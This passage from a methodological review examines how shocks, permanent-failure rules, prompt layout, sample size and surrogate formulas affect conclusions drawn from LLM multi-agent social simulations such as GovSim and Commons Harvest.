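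## What can be injected where, and how far the findings hold

An experimenter with access to the program can change almost anything in a simulated society at almost any time. The table lists what researchers have changed, and whether they changed it during a run or only between runs. "Membership" covers the agents' instructions and language models as well as their number. A dash means no rule or figure of that kind is known.

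| Environment | Changed during a run | Changed only between runs | Permanent failure | Runs per condition | Recovery measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim's lake, pasture and river | Membership: greedy newcomer | Messages: no discussion | Stock below 5 units | 5 per scenario | No |
| Shrinking lake | Resources: capacity | Laws, treasury | Starved agents, collapsed stock | 40 (8 models, 5 seeds) | No |
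| Shared energy reserve | Nothing | Resources: regrowth | – | 10 per model | No |
| Energy Society | Nothing | Resources: jobs | – | 5 | No |
| Commons Harvest | Resources: apples; membership: bots | Messages: talk or silence | Trees without apples | 5 (2024 study) | Yes |
| The Crash | Nothing | Membership: price-holding firms; demand: firms compared | Bankrupt firms | 3 | No |
| The Lemon Market | Nothing | Membership: fake sellers | – | 3 | No |
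| Double auction | Nothing | Membership: models | – | 10 | No |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Nothing beyond the game's own supply problems | Membership: models | Long unpaid fees | 4 games | No |
| Town in Nepal | Demand: tourists | Demand: tourists | – | Pairs with matched seeds | – |
| Beer Game | Demand: customer orders | Messages: type of information | – | – | Yes |
| Barter market | Membership: defectors | Trading rules | – | 1 | Yes |
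| BazaarBench | Membership: new instructions | Membership: models | – | 3 per model | No |
| Magentic Marketplace | Nothing | Messages: false descriptions | – | 5 | No |
| Market with warrants | Nothing | Messages: bad news | – | 5 | No |
| EconAgent and EconAI | Messages: emergency | Membership: models | – | 1 pair (EconAgent) | Yes |
| AgentSociety | Messages: storm; resources: income | – | – | 1 (income) | Yes (storm) |
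| Emergence World | Nothing | Membership: models | Dead agents | 1 published | No |
| CIVA | Nothing | Membership: values | Dead residents | 3 | No |
| Network of 40 cooperators | Membership: six defect | Network | – | Mostly 1 | Yes |
| Two players with delays | Nothing | Timing of reactions | – | 10 | No |
| Teams solving tasks | Messages: lost, late or altered | Team structure | – | 100 tasks | Only as task success |

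In half of these environments, researchers changed something during the run, mostly the membership or the messages. None raised a cost partway through, although this would be easy in The Crash.

GovSim's code is public, so anyone can add a shock, such as removing half of the fish in month four. But Piatti and colleagues only added a fisher. Curvo and colleagues published their own version of the code and mixed language models from the start. Emergence World also advertises shocks that its published comparison of towns did not use.

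Changing a number in the program may not be enough, because a prompt can still contain the old one, as in Rehm's shrinking lake. An experimenter who wants agents to respond to a loss has to check every sentence in the prompts that mentions the lost quantity.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Six of the environments have some measurement of recovery. Of these, only Commons Harvest has a rule that makes failure permanent, and that rule applies to single trees. Nobody measured recovery in the environments where a whole lake, a firm or an agent can disappear for good.

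GovSim's rule of ending a run when the stock falls below 5 tons can determine whether a study finds any recovery. In the lake example, suppose a shock in month four leaves 6 tons of fish, and all five fishers stop fishing. The stock grows to 12, 24, 48 and 96 tons, and the lake is full again in month nine. If the shock left 4 tons and the run continued, the stock would grow to 8, 16, 32 and 64 tons, and the lake would also be full in month nine. Because GovSim ends the second run, a study would find full recovery from a loss of 94 per cent and none from a loss of 96 per cent, even though the fishers behaved the same way in both cases.

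The length of the run also limits recovery. If the 6 tons are left in month ten instead of month four, the stock can reach only 24 tons by month twelve, however careful the fishers are. "No recovery" can therefore mean that the group failed, that the rules made recovery impossible, or that the run ended too soon.

The rules also determine what can come back.

| Environment | Lost for good | What can still recover |
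|---|---|---|
| GovSim | The whole stock | Nothing |
| Commons Harvest | A tree | Apples on the other trees |
| The Crash | A firm | Total sales, as customers move to the remaining firms |
| Shrinking lake | A starved agent | The stock, up to the reduced capacity |
| Emergence World | A dead agent | The population, if the town votes for a new agent |
| CIVA | A dead resident | The population, if residents pay for new ones |
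| Energy reserve | Nothing | The whole reserve, if agents refill it from their own surplus |

A permanent failure also distorts averages. Suppose four of ten lakes collapse after a shock and the other six return to 90 per cent of their normal stock. Average recovery is 90 per cent among the survivors but 54 per cent across all ten lakes, so a study should report both the collapses and the survivors' recovery. To measure the effect of the rule that makes failure permanent, an experimenter could repeat the same shock under a softer rule, for example by restocking a collapsed lake with 5 tons or letting a bankrupt firm return with $100.

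### One character in three layouts

Results can also depend on details that nobody meant to study. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Both copies had the same character, a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers described this character in a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

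GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the paragraph, while DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation changed by about 1 point. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a larger analysis by the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also varied how the prompt describes the game and the history of play. The table gives the largest gap in cooperation between any two versions. Gaps that could be due to chance are in brackets.

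| Gap in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the character | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Neutral, moral or risk-based description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
| Form of the history | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

GPT-5.2's largest gap is a fall in cooperation from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent. DeepSeek's gap of 7.7 points is probably larger than the earlier figure because it comes from a different pair of layouts.

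But the two prompts also differed slightly in wording. The paragraph opens with "You are a strategic participant", while the list leaves this out and ends with a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive. A stricter test would keep every word and change only the line breaks. The program also records a defection when it still can't read an answer after one retry, so a layout that produced more unreadable answers would appear to reduce cooperation.

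Testing one agent alone is a poor guide to how sensitive a society will be, because a second agent can magnify the effect. The switch from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average when it played against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, and by 75 points when it played against a copy of itself. The Claude and Gemini models were also more sensitive against copies of themselves, but DeepSeek was slightly less so.

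The audits also need repeating. Both papers also simulate a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions post and reply for 15 rounds. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five made them interact more with like-minded agents, while changing their chance of being active in a round made no significant difference. The second paper found an effect of activity but not of the number of posts. The papers use different statistical tests and may also compare different settings.

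### What an audit has to vary

Ye and colleagues organize such checks in TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It separates changes to the simulated system, at three levels, from changes to how a prompt presents the same system. The examples in the last column apply it to the lake.

| Part of the audit | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (micro level) | Model, character, reasoning, memory | Another model plays the fishers |
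| Interaction (meso level) | Who acts when and sees what; timing and target of an intervention | The newcomer arrives in month two or six |
| System (macro level) | Environment, network, size and mix of the population | Ten fishers share a lake twice as large |
| Representation | Layout, wording, order of instructions, form of the history | Past catches appear as a table or as sentences |

How much checking a study needs depends on what it claims. A study that only suggests something could happen needs a modest check that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model. One that explains why something happens needs more checking, and one that advises on policy needs the most.

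The procedure has five steps. Researchers state the claim, choose the changes to test, and decide in advance how much variation is compatible with the claim. They then report the size and uncertainty of each effect and limit the claim to the conditions in which it held.

Suppose the claim is that a group of fishers can survive the loss of half its fish. The regrowth rate is part of the problem being studied, so if the group survives only with fast regrowth, the claim still holds for fast-growing stocks. Ye and colleagues call such a claim "scope-limited". If survival depends on the layout of the fishers' character descriptions, which isn't part of the problem, the claim is "implementation-sensitive", and nobody should present it as a finding about how groups cope with loss. If a change has no significant effect, that doesn't prove the claim is robust, since the test may have been too small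 to detect one.

Testing a claim about resilience requires comparing disturbed runs with undisturbed ones, so the audit has to repeat both. The survival rates below are invented to illustrate why.

| Layout | Undisturbed | With the shock | Effect of the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| List, first possibility | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| List, second possibility | 90% | 40% | −50 points |

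If the list lowers survival to 50 per cent even in runs without a shock, the group manages its lake badly, but the shock lowers survival by no more than it did without the list. If survival stays at 90 per cent without a shock but falls to 40 per cent with one, the list has made the group less resilient. An audit that included only runs with a shock could not distinguish these cases, because it would find lower survival with the list in both.

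A low baseline can also hide damage. GPT-5.2's cooperation with the list was already down to 23 per cent, so a shock could lower it by 23 points at most. None of the shock experiments in the opening table appears to have repeated both kinds of run with several layouts. Doing so seems worthwhile, because a single added note could reverse the result of Rehm's exile ballots.

### How many runs are enough?

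Detecting a drop in survival from 50 to 30 per cent takes far more runs than most of these studies have. With p₁ and p₂ as the two survival rates, a standard formula gives the number of runs per condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90.2

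That means 91 runs with the shock and 91 without it. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, needs about 103 of each. The next table gives the chance that this test detects the drop with fewer runs.

| Runs per condition | 3 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 30% | 0% | 4% | 10% | About 35% | About 80% |

With three runs per condition, the test can never reach significance, because even three survivals against none gives a p-value of 0.1. Piatti and colleagues' newcomer experiment is close to the third column, and a study of that size would miss such a drop nine times out of ten.

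Fewer runs are enough when the effect is large or the measure is finer than survival. For example, ten runs per condition gave a clear result for the energy reserve.

But running a single prompt a hundred times only makes the result for that prompt more precise. Testing three layouts with and without a shock, at 100 runs each, takes 600 runs for one model, which quickly becomes unaffordable for larger societies.

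### Replacing the agents with formulas

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proposes a way to avoid most of this cost. Itkin collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from a language model, fits a simple formula, called a surrogate, to them, and then runs a society of these surrogates on a laptop. The surrogate for EconAgent's households has 12 parameters and calculates monthly work and spending decisions from a few numbers, such as the interest rate. Collecting six thousand decisions from a DeepSeek model cost 67 cents.

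Before fitting anything, Itkin checks whether a result depends on the agents' behavior. One of EconAgent's two well-known patterns, the link between unemployment and output, fails this check. Households that decide by tossing a coin reproduce it with a correlation of −0.998, because output in that economy follows almost directly from the number of people at work. The same check would suit shock experiments, since a recovery that also occurs with randomly acting agents comes from the simulation's rules.

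A surrogate treats the population as many copies of one average agent. Whether that works depends mainly on what each agent reacts to:

| Each agent reacts to | Surrogate's error as the society grows |
|---|---|
| One signal that everyone sees, such as inflation | Shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √N |
| A signal shared within its community | Levels off, at a lower value if there are more communities |
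| Its own neighbors | Stays or grows |

N is the number of agents, so quadrupling it halves the error in the first case. Itkin tested these predictions on graphs and on decisions from real models, and most held. One exception was the decision to work. When each household misread the signal in its own way, the errors didn't cancel out, because the model's willingness to work responds to the signal in a strongly nonlinear way.

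Itkin also reproduced the behavior of eight published simulations, but not their exact figures with the original models. The surrogates reproduce any sensitivity to prompt wording. When the DeepSeek model decided without reasoning first, stronger wording about inflation changed the correlation between unemployment and wage growth from −0.43 to +0.04. When it reasoned first, the correlation stayed clearly negative under both wordings.

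None of Itkin's main tests involves a sudden shock, and there are good reasons to expect trouble with shocks. Suppose five fishers each take 10 tons a month from a lake that always holds 100 tons at the start of the month. The rules "take 10 tons" and "take a tenth of the stock" both fit these data perfectly. If half the fish die, fishers who follow the first rule empty the lake that month. Those who follow the second take 25 tons in all, and the stock holds at 50. Data from the calm months can't show which rule the model would follow.

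Small errors can also grow faster after a shock. Itkin gives an upper limit for the total error after T steps, if the surrogate is wrong by at most ε in each step and the simulation multiplies existing differences by at most L:

error ≤ ε × (L^T − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

In a full lake with cautious fishers, a small error in the catch disappears because the stock returns to 100 tons either way. When the stock is low, it doubles each month and so does any error, so L is 2. A surrogate that misjudges each next month's stock by 1 ton can be wrong by 31 tons after five months, which could decide whether the lake survives.

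A shock may also break the assumption that the agents are alike and see the same thing. An average hides one greedy newcomer, and a message failure leaves agents with different information. Agents that remember a crisis may also stay cautious long after the stock has returned to normal, an effect that a formula using only the current stock would leave out.

Some of this is easy to fix because Itkin's decisions come from hypothetical situations. An experimenter can ask a model what it would catch from a half-empty lake without running a simulation until the lake reaches that state. A fair test would fit one surrogate to decisions at 80 to 100 tons and another to decisions at all levels. Both would predict what happens when half the fish die, and full runs with the language model would show how far off each prediction is.
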